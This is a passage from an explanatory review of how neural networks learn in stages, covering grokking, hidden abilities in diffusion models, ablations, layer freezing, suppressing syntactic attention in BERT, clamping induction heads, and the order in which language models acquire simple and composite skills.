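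Nanda and colleagues found that the score took much longer to rise with less weight decay, and never rose without weight decay or another form of regularisation. With enough training data, there was no delay between learning the training pairs and learning the rest. Barez and colleagues report that a theory in which memorising and generalising solutions compete also correctly predicted new effects, including ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising.

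*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) predicts a delay between memorising and generalising only if the memorising solution has much larger weights than the general one. In its experiments, all 20 runs on modular multiplication showed grokking. On sparse parity, accuracy on training and unseen examples rose together.

Cleanup can't explain every plateau. Naidu and colleagues' networks never saw an example twice, so they had no memorised answers to remove. Their loss was probably flat because they could not yet combine the parts. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025) found that grokking on modular arithmetic also occurs in Recursive Feature Machines, which are not neural networks and learn features of the data without gradient descent.

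### Extracting answers that the network gets wrong

Two later studies of modular addition recovered correct answers from networks that were still giving wrong ones. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained networks with one hidden layer to add modulo 31. At regular intervals during training, they fitted a new output layer to the network's internal features, using only the training pairs, and tested it on the remaining pairs. They never put this layer into the network, so it did not affect training.

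They ran the experiment 20 times and examined updates 4,500 to 12,000, a period they had chosen in advance. Throughout this period, every network got all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, but accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to over 90%. The new output layer reached 90% more than 3,000 updates before the network's own did. The internal features had therefore become good enough to solve the task while the network's own output layer was still using them badly.

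In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks to add modulo 97, with wrong answers for 30% of the training pairs. The finished networks scored only 0.40% on unseen pairs, less than the 1% expected from guessing. Swaroop then read a frequency and a set of phases from each internal unit and replaced the unit's weights with perfect waves of that frequency and those phases. The rebuilt networks scored 95.8%. A network rebuilt from an early checkpoint, before its accuracy on unseen pairs had risen, also had substantial accuracy.

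This is good evidence that the weights contained the right frequencies and phases, since a control with random weights ruled out the possibility that the accuracy came from the rebuilding procedure. But Swaroop supplied the shape of the waves and the method for using them. A network's weights can contain most of an algorithm that the network can't carry out.

### Image generators with hidden abilities

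A more direct test is to make the network itself produce the right output. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) did this with diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The models were trained on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, a combination that was not in the training data. Each request was a short list of numbers giving the size and colour. A separate classifier judged the images.

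The models first produced something close to one of the familiar combinations, such as a small red circle. Which combination they produced depended on how visibly the training images differed. The models learned colour sooner when red and blue contrasted strongly, and size sooner when the sizes differed more.

Park and colleagues then tested saved checkpoints from five runs in three ways:

- With ordinary requests, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never succeeded.
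- With an intervention on the internal state, they strengthened the component that represents a concept such as blue. All five runs then produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps.
- With an exaggerated request, they changed only the input, for example from a slightly blue colour (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to a bluer one (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). This also worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps.

None of these methods worked much before 6,000 steps. To find out what changed afterwards, Park and colleagues took the part of the final network that processes the request and put it into earlier checkpoints. When the final model could answer ordinary requests, the modified checkpoints could too, starting from about when the other methods began to work. So the later training seems mainly to have connected ordinary requests to an ability the model already had.

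The gap can be much longer. In a test on celebrity photographs, a model still could not produce women wearing hats from ordinary requests after two million training steps, but interventions on its internal state produced them from about 500,000 steps.

This is stronger evidence of an ability than a successful probe, because the network produces the image itself. The exaggerated request is particularly convincing because it changes the network's internal state only through the normal input. Anyone testing a model at a checkpoint therefore can't conclude from failure on ordinary prompts that the ability is absent.

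Park and colleagues distinguish their result from grokking. In modular addition, the internal mechanism forms gradually and only the score jumps. In their image models, the ability to combine size and colour appeared suddenly even when they intervened on the internal state. However, they measured this ability by the accuracy of finished images, which could jump even if the underlying representation improved smoothly. They did not work out the mechanism, as Nanda and colleagues had done for modular addition, so they can't rule this out.

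### Which objections the ablations answer

A probe may detect information that the network doesn't use. An ablation can show whether the particular network tested uses it. Naidu and colleagues found that their addition networks needed the carry, but that the 16-bit one did not need the direction for the next input bit.

A harmful ablation is not conclusive, because a direction that represents the carry may also contain other information. Removing a random direction is a fairly weak control for this, since a random direction usually contains little that matters. A harmless ablation is even less conclusive, because a second copy of the information may be enough to preserve performance, as with the redundant code in Avida. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes interventions on a set of directions associated with carrying in language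 models. The results did not support a simple causal account, but the paper notes that this doesn't mean the carry information was absent.

Ablations can test whether the network needs the intermediate quantities a researcher chose, but they can't find quantities the researcher left out. They therefore don't answer the objection that someone who already knew an algorithm chose the quantities. A person doing modular addition would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total reached 113. A researcher who probed only for that subtraction could have missed the rotation mechanism and concluded that nothing was happening during the plateau.

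Nanda and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from the finished network, but that makes restricted loss one of the warning signals available only in hindsight. They also say that they have no way to predict when the score will jump. A mechanism found in one network also may not describe another. Swaroop's networks used weights shaped like square waves, which switch between two values, whereas Nanda and colleagues had found smooth ones.

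Some measures need less prior knowledge. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's new output layer requires only the task's correct answers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) does not assume the rotation mechanism in its analysis of how networks learn modular addition.

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small Transformers to add neighbouring numbers in a list, modulo 17. During the plateau, the networks tended to repeat the same output, and their internal states at different positions became nearly identical. Both tendencies weakened before the loss dropped. At the same time, the networks began to attend to the right inputs, and strengthening that pattern during training shortened the plateau. The decline in repetition is a sign of progress that researchers can measure without knowing the solution, unlike attention to the right inputs.

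The ablations also can't show whether large models trained on ordinary text behave the same way, because Naidu and colleagues, like Nanda and colleagues, studied small networks that each learned a single task. Gopalani and Hu did find repetition and similar internal states early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of language models with public checkpoints. This makes a comparable early stage in large models more likely, but it isn't evidence that they build particular algorithms while their scores are flat.

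*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) comes closer by tracking features in two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into simpler features without a list of what to look for, and ablates the persistent features to test whether they matter. Most of the changes happened in the first 10,000 of 143,000 training steps. The study used only three checkpoints up to that point, at steps 0, 1,000 and 10,000, which is too few to tell whether a feature formed gradually or all at once.

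## Blocking a stage of learning to test whether it is needed

To test whether a network must learn one ability before another, researchers can interfere with the earlier ability during training. If the later ability depends on it, delaying or preventing the earlier one should have the same effect on the later one. This is a more direct test than ablating the finished network or observing the order in which abilities appear. Ablation can show that a trained addition network uses its carries, but not that it had to learn them before it could add, and one ability may appear before another just because it is easier.

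### Stones, potions and cubes

Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, studied the order in which transformers learn the structure of Alchemy, a puzzle in which potions turn one stone into another. Each set of rules, called a chemistry, has eight stones at the corners of an imaginary cube. A potion turns a stone into the one at a neighbouring corner. Potions come in three pairs with opposite effects, such as red and green, and each pair works along one axis of the cube.

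A stone has a colour, a size, a roundness and a reward, which together give 108 possible stones. The reward is only a label here, but it follows a fixed pattern. One corner has +15 and its three neighbours have +1. The opposite corner has −3 and its neighbours have −1.

The experimenters trained a Transformer with four layers and about 2 million parameters. Each input lists examples from one chemistry, then gives a stone and one or more potions, and the network must choose the resulting stone from the 108. The test chemistries did not appear in training, so the network could not succeed by memorising them. There were three versions of the task:

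- **Withheld pair:** The examples show single potions but leave out one pair, and the question is about a potion from that pair.
- **Composition:** The examples show the effect of every single potion, and the question asks for the result of two to five potions in a row.
- **Decomposition:** The examples show only the results of sequences of two to five potions, and the question asks about a single potion.

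The cube structure makes the withheld-pair task solvable. Without the withheld pair of potions, the examples form two separate squares of four stones. Only one potion of each pair works on any given stone, so a stone's partner in the other square is the one on which the same two visible potions work.

### Splitting accuracy into stages

For the withheld-pair task, Saha and colleagues wrote accuracy as a product:

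P(correct stone) = P(one of the eight) × P(correct half, given one of the eight) × P(correct stone, given the correct half).

The "correct half" is the square that contains the answer. Each factor counts only the answers that satisfy the earlier conditions, so the factors can rise in any order. This avoids a problem with ordinary composite scores, which can't pass a threshold before their components do.

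The network learned to choose one of the eight stones between about epochs 20 and 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Between epochs 100 and 240, it learned to pick the correct stone whenever it chose the correct half. It did not learn which half was correct until epochs 220 to 320.

Saha and colleagues attribute this odd order to the rewards. A stone with reward +15, for example, always has neighbours with reward +1, so the network could guess a neighbour without working out the whole cube. Only one of the three neighbours lies in the correct half, so any neighbour guessed in that half was right. But a network that guessed evenly among all three would choose the correct half only a third of the time. Accuracy at choosing the half did fall temporarily, between about epochs 100 and 200.

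To test this explanation, the experimenters hid the reward of the stone in the question at every checkpoint. Accuracy then rose above 40% but did not reach 100%, and the network was better at finding the correct half than at finding the exact stone within it. So it could use the two halves to narrow down its answer without the reward. But this ablation didn't affect training, so it doesn't show what a network would learn if it never saw useful rewards.

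The stages also come from a small number of successful runs. The experimenters tried 54 combinations of settings and seeds for each task, and on the withheld-pair task only about four runs (roughly 7%) completed the final stage. They analysed the earliest success for each of three seeds.

### Combining steps and inferring them

On the composition task, the network first learned to choose one of the eight stones, then one reachable in the given number of moves, and finally the correct one. It learned to combine five potions about as quickly as two.

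Saha and colleagues suspect that the shape of the cube explains this, which seems plausible. The last potion used from each pair determines the final position in that direction, so a network can find the answer without following the whole path. With this shortcut, five moves are not much harder than two.

Decomposition took longer as the example sequences grew. For many epochs, accuracy stayed at 12.5%, the result of guessing among the eight stones. A potion always leads from one face of the cube to the opposite face, so it has only four possible results. The network was slow to learn which four, but then soon found the correct stone.

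| Task | Potions in a sequence | Input length in tokens | Runs that completed the final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 2 | 270 | about 30% |
| Composition | 3 | 271 | about 48% |
| Composition | 4 | 272 | about 70% |
| Composition | 5 | 273 | about 30% |
| Decomposition | 2 | 581 | 100% |
| Decomposition | 3 | 1,253 | about 44% |
| Decomposition | 4 | 2,021 | about 30% |
| Decomposition | 5 | 3,605 | about 13% |

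Saha and colleagues conclude that the model combines single steps robustly but struggles to infer them from longer examples. The success rates support a narrower claim, that composition and decomposition differ in how their difficulty grows with sequence length. With two-potion sequences, every decomposition run succeeded, compared with about 30% of composition runs.

Input length may explain part of that growth. Between two and five potions, the decomposition inputs grew to six times their length, while the composition inputs grew by three tokens. Padding the two-potion examples to 3,605 tokens would help show whether the delay comes from the reasoning or just from the amount of text.

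The order of the stages was not completely fixed. In failed runs on five-potion decomposition, the network improved at picking the correct stone from the potion's four possible results before it learned which four stones were possible. It chose stones with plausible rewards but rarely the right one, so it had probably become stuck on the reward pattern.

### Freezing one layer at a time

Freezing a layer means fixing its parameters while the rest of the network keeps training. Saha and colleagues trained networks normally up to a chosen epoch, then froze either one of the four Transformer layers or the embedding layer, which converts each input token into a list of numbers. They repeated this at intervals of 10 epochs, with three seeds, in about 4,700 runs across all tasks. They counted a stage as complete when its accuracy reached 95% and stayed there for three more epochs.

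On the withheld-pair task, freezing a Transformer layer delayed both later stages when it was done soon after the network had learned to choose among the eight stones. Early freezing had the largest effect on finding the correct half, often delaying it greatly or preventing it within the 1,000 epochs allowed. It delayed finding the exact stone within that half less, but still noticeably. Later freezing caused less delay, and eventually none that the experimenters could distinguish from normal variation.

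Freezing the embedding layer did not noticeably delay finding the exact stone and had little effect on finding the correct half. Results were broadly similar for composition and decomposition. The Transformer layers often had to keep changing for longer than the embedding layer, with exceptions such as the final stage of three-potion decomposition.

The average delays are hard to interpret because the experimenters recorded a delay of 1,000 epochs for any run that never completed a stage. If one of three runs fails and the other two are unaffected, the average is 333 epochs, the same as if all three were 333 epochs late.

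Saha and colleagues present these experiments as causal evidence for the order of the stages. The experiments are good evidence that the layers had to keep changing after the first stage. But freezing a layer doesn't remove the ability to choose among the eight stones, so it can't show that later stages depend on that ability.

In this task, the dependence is partly true by definition. The correct stone is always one of the eight and always in the correct half, so any network that solves the task must satisfy both conditions. It is still unclear whether a network must learn them separately and in a particular order. The reward shortcut would be a better target for an experiment, since a network could in principle solve the task without it. A researcher could assign rewards at random throughout training and see whether the network learned the correct half sooner, later or not at all.

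### Suppressing a grammatical attention pattern

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had earlier blocked a more specific stage. They trained BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads come to focus on grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for example, one head might link *nests* to *ugly* and another *nests* to *builds*.

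This pattern, called syntactic attention structure, appeared abruptly at about the same point in every run, during a steep fall in the loss between 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, scores began to rise quickly on BLiMP, a test in which the model must prefer a grammatical sentence to a very similar ungrammatical one. Both changes were still abrupt when Chen and colleagues used continuous measures instead of accuracy.

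A comparison of 25 BERT models trained with different seeds gave no sign that more of this structure meant better grammar. But all 25 had developed the structure, so the comparison couldn't show what happens without it. Chen and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss:

*L* = *L*₀ + *λ* Σ *γ*(*i*, *j*).

Here *L*₀ is the usual loss, and *γ*(*i*, *j*) measures the strongest attention between two grammatically linked words. A positive *λ* penalises the structure and a negative *λ* promotes it. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks on which the model receives further training.

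| Treatment of the structure | Loss on missing words | GLUE score | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

With the structure suppressed throughout training, the abrupt rise in BLiMP scores disappeared, but the model still had about 70% of the normal model's advantage over guessing, which gives a score of 0.5. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability is therefore too strong. Their statement that the model eventually finds "alternative ways to represent some of" these abilities fits the scores better. Promoting the structure didn't improve the final BLiMP score.

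The timing provides further evidence of a link. When Chen and colleagues made the structure appear earlier or later, grammatical ability still rose afterwards. This is more convincing than seeing the same order in an ordinary run, where the two changes might occur independently.

Suppression also revealed a competing strategy. The suppressed model's loss dropped sharply at about 6,000 steps, well before the normal drop. When the experimenters removed the penalty at 3,000 steps, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower than normal, though this advantage faded with longer training. After much longer suppression, the structure never increased abruptly, even after the penalty was removed.

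Models did worst when the penalty ended during their switch to the competing strategy, even compared with models that were penalized for longer. The harm therefore depended on when the penalty ended as well as on how long it had blocked the structure.

### Supplying parts of a circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) supplied parts of a mechanism ready-made and observed how quickly the rest formed. Their two-layer Transformer received two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. It had to give the label of the repeated character. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the network had to look up the answer in the input.

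The network's accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time while it chose between the two labels it had just been given, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. Barez and colleagues explain that an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, which must first pass information about each token to the next position. In this task, the earlier head attaches each character to its label. The induction head can then match the repeated character to the right label and copy that label to the output.

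Singh and colleagues used a method called clamping. From the start of training, they replaced a signal inside the network with the value it would have if one part already worked perfectly. The remaining parts learned as usual.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What happened to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Most of the mechanism | Plateau and drop much as before |
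| Whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Much sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First-layer step and matching | Small plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |
| First-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth decline |

A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose three parts have strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, and the network succeeds when *abc* = 1. With a squared-error loss of ½(1 − *abc*)², gradient descent increases *a* at a rate of *bc*(1 − *abc*). If all three start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If *b* and *c* are instead fixed at 1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times as fast, and *a* approaches its final value without a plateau. When all three start small, learning plateaus because each part is of little use until the others work, as with the relevant weights in a parity network.

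A progress measure can fail to show this. In the same model, a researcher could take each checkpoint of a normal run, set *b* and *c* to 1, and calculate the loss. The result would still jump, because *a* grew slowly while *b* and *c* were small, so learning *a* would itself look abrupt. The same caution applies to restricted loss in modular addition, because it is also calculated from modified checkpoints of a normal run.

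Clamping also helped explain why some data delayed the jump. Of the two steps, more kinds of character slowed only the learning of matching, and more labels slowed only the learning of copying. Copying could delay the whole mechanism, although earlier work had often treated it as the easy part.

### Other routes and unintended damage

Blocking a component may have little effect if another can do the same job. Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one of the eight second-layer heads active. The networks learned the task no matter which head it was, though later than usual. Similarly, Avida populations could still evolve EQU when any one of the simpler functions went unrewarded.

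Building an alternative into the model can also replace much of a stage of learning. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a component that copies earlier text directly. Models with 1.7 billion parameters and this component had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, yet copied better, so copying doesn't require the usual number of induction heads.

An intervention can also disrupt more than the stage it targets. Singh and colleagues found that making one first-layer head attend perfectly to the previous token hardly changed the speed of learning. Doing the same to every first-layer head slowed learning severely, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. Freezing a whole layer carries the same risk, since one layer may contribute to several stages.

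A frozen layer that works perfectly can still be hard for the rest of the network to use. Singh and colleagues gave new networks the first layer of a fully trained network. The new networks learned much faster when that layer came from a run with the same seed, even though layers from other seeds performed the same function. The layers from other seeds stored their results in different formats, so the second layer had to adapt.

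The rest of a network can also come to rely on a part it could have done without. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) reports that all 13 runs of a simulated network succeeded when one type of neuron was absent from the start, but 2 of 13 failed when those neurons were removed at epoch 5. These numbers are too small to establish a difference in failure rates. One seed still illustrates the problem, with 99.5% accuracy when the neurons were never present and 53% when they were removed at epoch 5.

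Controls can separate some of these effects. For BERT, a researcher could penalise attention between words that are not grammatically linked but are as close together as words that are. If this lowered BLiMP scores as much as penalising attention between linked words, the loss of grammatical attention would not explain the drop.

Another option is to change the training objective, which leaves every part of the network free to learn. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) does this in language models of 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, to study how more abstract uses of earlier text emerge when copying is suppressed. It masks the loss on every token that copying an earlier continuation would predict correctly. This also means the model learns from fewer tokens, so a fair comparison would mask the same number at random.

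## The order in which language models acquire simple and combined skills

Blocking a stage of learning takes a new training run for every test, which is usually too expensive for a large language model. Researchers can instead test the checkpoints that several organisations have published for their open models. In April 2026, a team of researchers used such checkpoints to test what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models learn skills in a predictable order, with simple skills before the combinations that use them, even though nobody arranges their training text from easy to hard.

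### Three claims about order

The team tested ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and LLM360 families. They used about 20 checkpoints of each model, covering up to a trillion tokens of training (300 billion for Pythia).

The 53 simple tasks include copying a string, making a noun plural, translating a word, naming a country's capital and identifying who a pronoun refers to. Some come from a kit of psychological tests published in 1976. The 38 composite tasks combine two or three simple operations in sequence, such as translating a word into French and then reversing its letters.

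Write *T*(*m*, *τ*) for the emergence time of task *τ* in model *m*. The hypothesis then makes three claims:

1. **Composition:** If task *c* combines *a* and *b*, then *T*(*m*, *c*) ≥ max(*T*(*m*, *a*), *T*(*m*, *b*)).
2. **Consistency:** For any two models, the emergence times put the tasks in a similar order.
3. **Representation:** If a model represents two tasks similarly inside, its accuracy on them follows similar curves during training.

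In one composite task, the model must give the "-ing" form of a verb in capital letters. If *g* is the step that turns *run* into *running* and *u* is the step that capitalises, the answer is *u*(*g*(run)) = *u*(running) = RUNNING. If a model passes the threshold on capitals after 10 billion tokens and on "-ing" forms after 30 billion, the first claim implies that it will not pass on the composite before 30 billion. If it passed on the composite at 20 billion, before one of the components, the team would count a weak inversion. If it passed at 5 billion, before both, they would count a strong inversion.

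The components in this example don't quite match the composite. The capitals task uses the 26 letters of the alphabet, whereas the composite uses 178 verbs. A model often represents *running* as one token but has to write RUNNING as several, so capitalising a verb takes more than turning *b* into *B*.

### A shared order, depending on the threshold

All the models learned copying and simple pronoun questions early. Changing the case of letters came next, followed by plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally a long tail of difficult and composite tasks.

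To compare two models, the team ranked the tasks by emergence time in each model and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the tasks emerged in the same order in both models, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.81 across all 45 pairs of models and was lowest, at 0.64, for OLMo-2 13B and Pythia 410M.

This agreement depends on how the team defined emergence. They repeated the analysis with nine of the models, or 36 pairs, under four definitions.

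| A task has emerged when the model reaches | Mean correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 50% of its own best score on the task | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of its own best score on the task | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

The team's explanation is that a model can pass a relative threshold without any real ability. A model whose best translation score is 10% passes the 50% relative threshold when it gets one word in twenty right. They think a model passes an absolute threshold closer to the moment when the underlying computation starts to work.

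That is reasonable, but absolute thresholds have their own problem. Each comparison includes the same number of tasks under all four definitions, although a model with 410 million parameters can hardly have reached 80% on nearly all of them. The team therefore seems to have kept tasks that a model never mastered, presumably by ranking them last. If so, two models' learning orders will look similar whenever the models fail at the same tasks. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, two models never learn the same 40 and learn the other 60 in unrelated orders. With the 40 tied for last place, the expected correlation between their rankings is still about 0.77.

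Relative thresholds remove this effect, because every model reaches half of its own best score at some point. Shared failures could therefore account for much of the gap between the absolute and relative results, but probably not for all the agreement. The strictest relative threshold still gives correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 for the three pairs among OLMo-2 7B, OLMo-2 13B and OLMo-3 7B. A correlation over only the tasks that both models master would be easier to interpret than either version.

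Small tests add noise to the emergence times. Each logic task has 12 true-or-false questions, and a model that guesses will get at least ten right, which passes the 80% threshold, about 2% of the time. Over 20 checkpoints, if the guesses are independent, it has about a one in three chance of passing at least once. Requiring three passes in a row almost eliminates these lucky results, and the mean correlation under that rule was still 0.79.

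### Composites that came before their components

The composite task emerged no earlier than its two components in 54 of 76 cases, well above the about 25 expected if the three emergence times were in random order without ties. The remaining cases were 19 weak inversions and three strong ones.

The meaning of this order is less clear. With about 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens, neighbouring checkpoints are about 50 billion tokens apart if evenly spaced. A composite that emerges between the same two checkpoints as its components counts as a success for the hypothesis, even if it came first. The expected order would also appear if a composite's success rate were the product of the success rates of independent steps, as in the ten-step task.

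The 22 inversions are therefore more informative than the 54 successes. In each inversion, the model passed the composite task while still failing a component task, so it can't have solved the composite by performing that component as the team tested it.

All three strong inversions involve the task of giving a first letter. The simple version gives the model a sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", and the answer is *t*. The composite versions give it a single word, such as AFGHANISTAN, and ask for the first letter in lower case. Finding the start of a word may be easier than finding the start of a sentence, in which case the composite doesn't contain the simple task. Some composites also have shortcuts. If the task is to reverse a word and give the first letter of the result, a model can just give the last letter of the original word. A model could also give the first letter of the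 Spanish for *hello* without translating, because *hola* starts with *h* too.

A component task only roughly matches the step a model uses. This problem is smaller for parity functions or binary addition, where a researcher can define every intermediate result exactly.

### Predicting a learning curve from a task vector

To test the third claim, the team used function vectors, also called task vectors. When a prompt contains solved examples of a task, the model's internal state changes in a way characteristic of that task. In 2024, Todd and colleagues extracted this change as a list of numbers and showed that adding it to the model's internal state during a prompt without examples often makes the model perform the task.

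The team extracted a vector for every task. They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy curve from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. The method, kernel ridge regression, calculates

*ŷ* = **k**ᵀ(**K** + *λ***I**)⁻¹**Y**.

**Y** contains the known curves, **K** contains the similarities between the vectors of the known tasks, and **k** contains the similarities between those vectors and the missing task's vector. The constant *λ* keeps the prediction from following the known curves too closely.

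The team made these predictions for 26 composite tasks in nine models, first from all the other tasks and then from only the simple ones. The table shows *R*², where 1 is a perfect fit, and the average error in percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | *R*², all tasks | *R*², simple tasks only | Error, all tasks | Error, simple tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.68 | 0.72 | 19.5 | 30.1 |
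| OLMo-2 1B | 0.72 | 0.60 | 7.0 | 28.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 6.8 | 20.8 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 7.9 | 21.5 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 9.9 | 24.2 |
| Average of all nine | 0.75 | 0.69 | 10.5 | 24.0 |

The predictions for translating a French word into English capitals in OLMo-2 7B were among the best, with an average error of 1.7 points and an *R*² of 0.99. For the same task from English into French, the average error was 6.8 points and *R*² was 0.51.

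When the predictions left out the other composite tasks, the average error more than doubled, while *R*² changed much less and rose for two of the models in the table. The predicted curves probably had roughly the right shape at the wrong height. The team attributes the larger errors to a composition bottleneck, a difficulty in combining skills that the simple tasks don't reveal. The successful predictions therefore depend on already knowing how the model learned other combinations. For capitalised plurals, those combinations include capitalised "-ing" forms and capitalised translations, which are nearly the same problem.

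Task vectors are of limited use as an early warning because the team built them only from examples that the model answered correctly, so the model must already be able to do the task at least sometimes. The method also uses the other tasks' curves over the same stretch of training. It can estimate a curve that nobody measured, which saves testing, but that is easier than forecasting an ability that no checkpoint has shown. Comparing the predictions with the plain average of the other composite curves would show how much the vectors add.

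### Difficulty, frequency and the quanta hypothesis

Many models might learn skills in the same order even if no skill depends on another. Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2025) found that the order in which language models learn school mathematics correlates with the human curriculum, even though the training data is in random order. A school curriculum places many topics after their prerequisites, but it also places easy topics before hard ones, and elementary arithmetic is probably more common in web text than later topics. Prerequisites, difficulty and frequency could each explain the correlation.

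The quanta hypothesis of Michaud and colleagues (2023) shows how far frequency alone can go. They model a network's abilities as separate units, or quanta, which it either has or lacks. Rank these by how often the training text calls for them, and suppose that the *k*-th is needed with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(1+*α*)). If the network learns the commonest first, and each unit saves the same amount of loss whenever it is needed, the loss still to be removed after *n* units is proportional to

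Σ_{*k*>*n*} *k*^(−(1+*α*)) ≈ *n*^(−*α*)/*α*.

With *α* = 0.5, the network has to learn four times as many units to halve the remaining loss. The total loss falls smoothly, as in Zhao's model. The power law also gives the curve a specific shape, which matches the regular fall in loss as language models grow.

In this simple version, the order comes only from frequency, and no unit depends on another. It still predicts that most composites will emerge late, because ordinary text seldom contains the French for *hello* spelled backwards. It is also consistent with the similar order in models trained on different data, because capital letters are far more common than translated words in nearly all large collections of web text.

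Researchers could separate frequency from composition by training a model on text in which a composite is common and one of its components is rare. If the composite still emerged only after the rare component, frequency would not explain the order. Another check would use existing checkpoints and require no new training. For each composite, researchers could pick two unrelated simple tasks that emerge at the same times as its components in most models. If composition explains the order, the composite should follow its own components more closely than the unrelated pair in the remaining models. Even then, showing that a model needs the component to learn the composite would require an intervention during training, as with grammatical attention in BERT.

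### Formal logic as a head start

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model on formal derivations before it saw any ordinary text, then followed its progress on some of the same tasks. Each line of a derivation is a premise or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A program generated the derivations from 247 rules, and the model learned to predict the next line. For example, from "*G* implies *Q*", "*F* implies *P*" and "*G* or *F*", it should derive "*Q* or *P*".

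After about 2.5 billion tokens of this training, the experimenters discarded the parts of the network tied to logical symbols and kept the layers in between. They then trained this 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For comparison, they trained one model from random parameters and two that had first been trained on other symbolic data.

| First stage of training | Final perplexity | Final accuracy on 17 tasks |
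|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Matching brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Formal derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Derivations improved accuracy most clearly on word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks.

Cheng and colleagues also report that the model trained on derivations reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the model without a first stage. But the latter finished at 77.3%, so it had apparently reached 80% and then fallen back. When scores fluctuate this much, the point at which a model first reaches 80% is a poor measure of how much a first stage speeds up learning. The choice of tasks may also favour models with a first stage, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of those models reached 80%. They trained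 one full run for each condition, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the gap.

If the advantage holds up, an earlier task can speed up a later one without being a step in it, which complicates the use of helped runs to identify components. Deriving "*Q* or *P*" isn't part of making a noun plural, and none of the logical vocabulary was carried over into the second stage. The derivations probably taught the layers something general, such as keeping track of which symbol stands for what. The comparison covers speed and final accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the skills arrived in the usual order. Finding the same order from such a different starting point would be good evidence for the consistency claim.

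### Finding the skills afterwards

Every result so far depends on a list of tasks written in advance. Researchers can instead record how the loss changes on many individual tokens and look for groups of tokens that improve together. Michaud and colleagues examined how the loss on individual tokens changes with model size and found that many tokens depend on several skills at once. The loss on these tokens falls in several stages, so they don't fit into a single group, a difficulty they call polygenic scaling.

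Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tackle this by also splitting each token's loss according to the direction in which the parameters moved. Write Δ*θ* for the change in the parameters between two checkpoints and *b* for one direction in parameter space. The part of the change in the loss on example *x* that belongs to *b* is roughly

⟨*b*, ∇*L*(*x*)⟩⟨*b*, Δ*θ*⟩ + ½*h*⟨*b*, Δ*θ*⟩².

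The first term multiplies the slope of the loss along *b* by the distance moved along *b*. The second corrects for the curvature *h* in that direction. The method, POLCA, uses the directions in which the loss has the strongest curvature. It sums these terms over training to give each token a separate curve for each direction. A program then groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes. A token that needs two skills can belong to one group in one direction and a different group in another.

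In a small Transformer learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated them by the digit's position (ones, tens and so on) but not by whether the digit needed a carry.

| What the program grouped | Largest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51% | 0% |
| Changes in ordinary loss | 52% | 0% |
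| Loss split by single parameters | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by POLCA | 97% | 36% |

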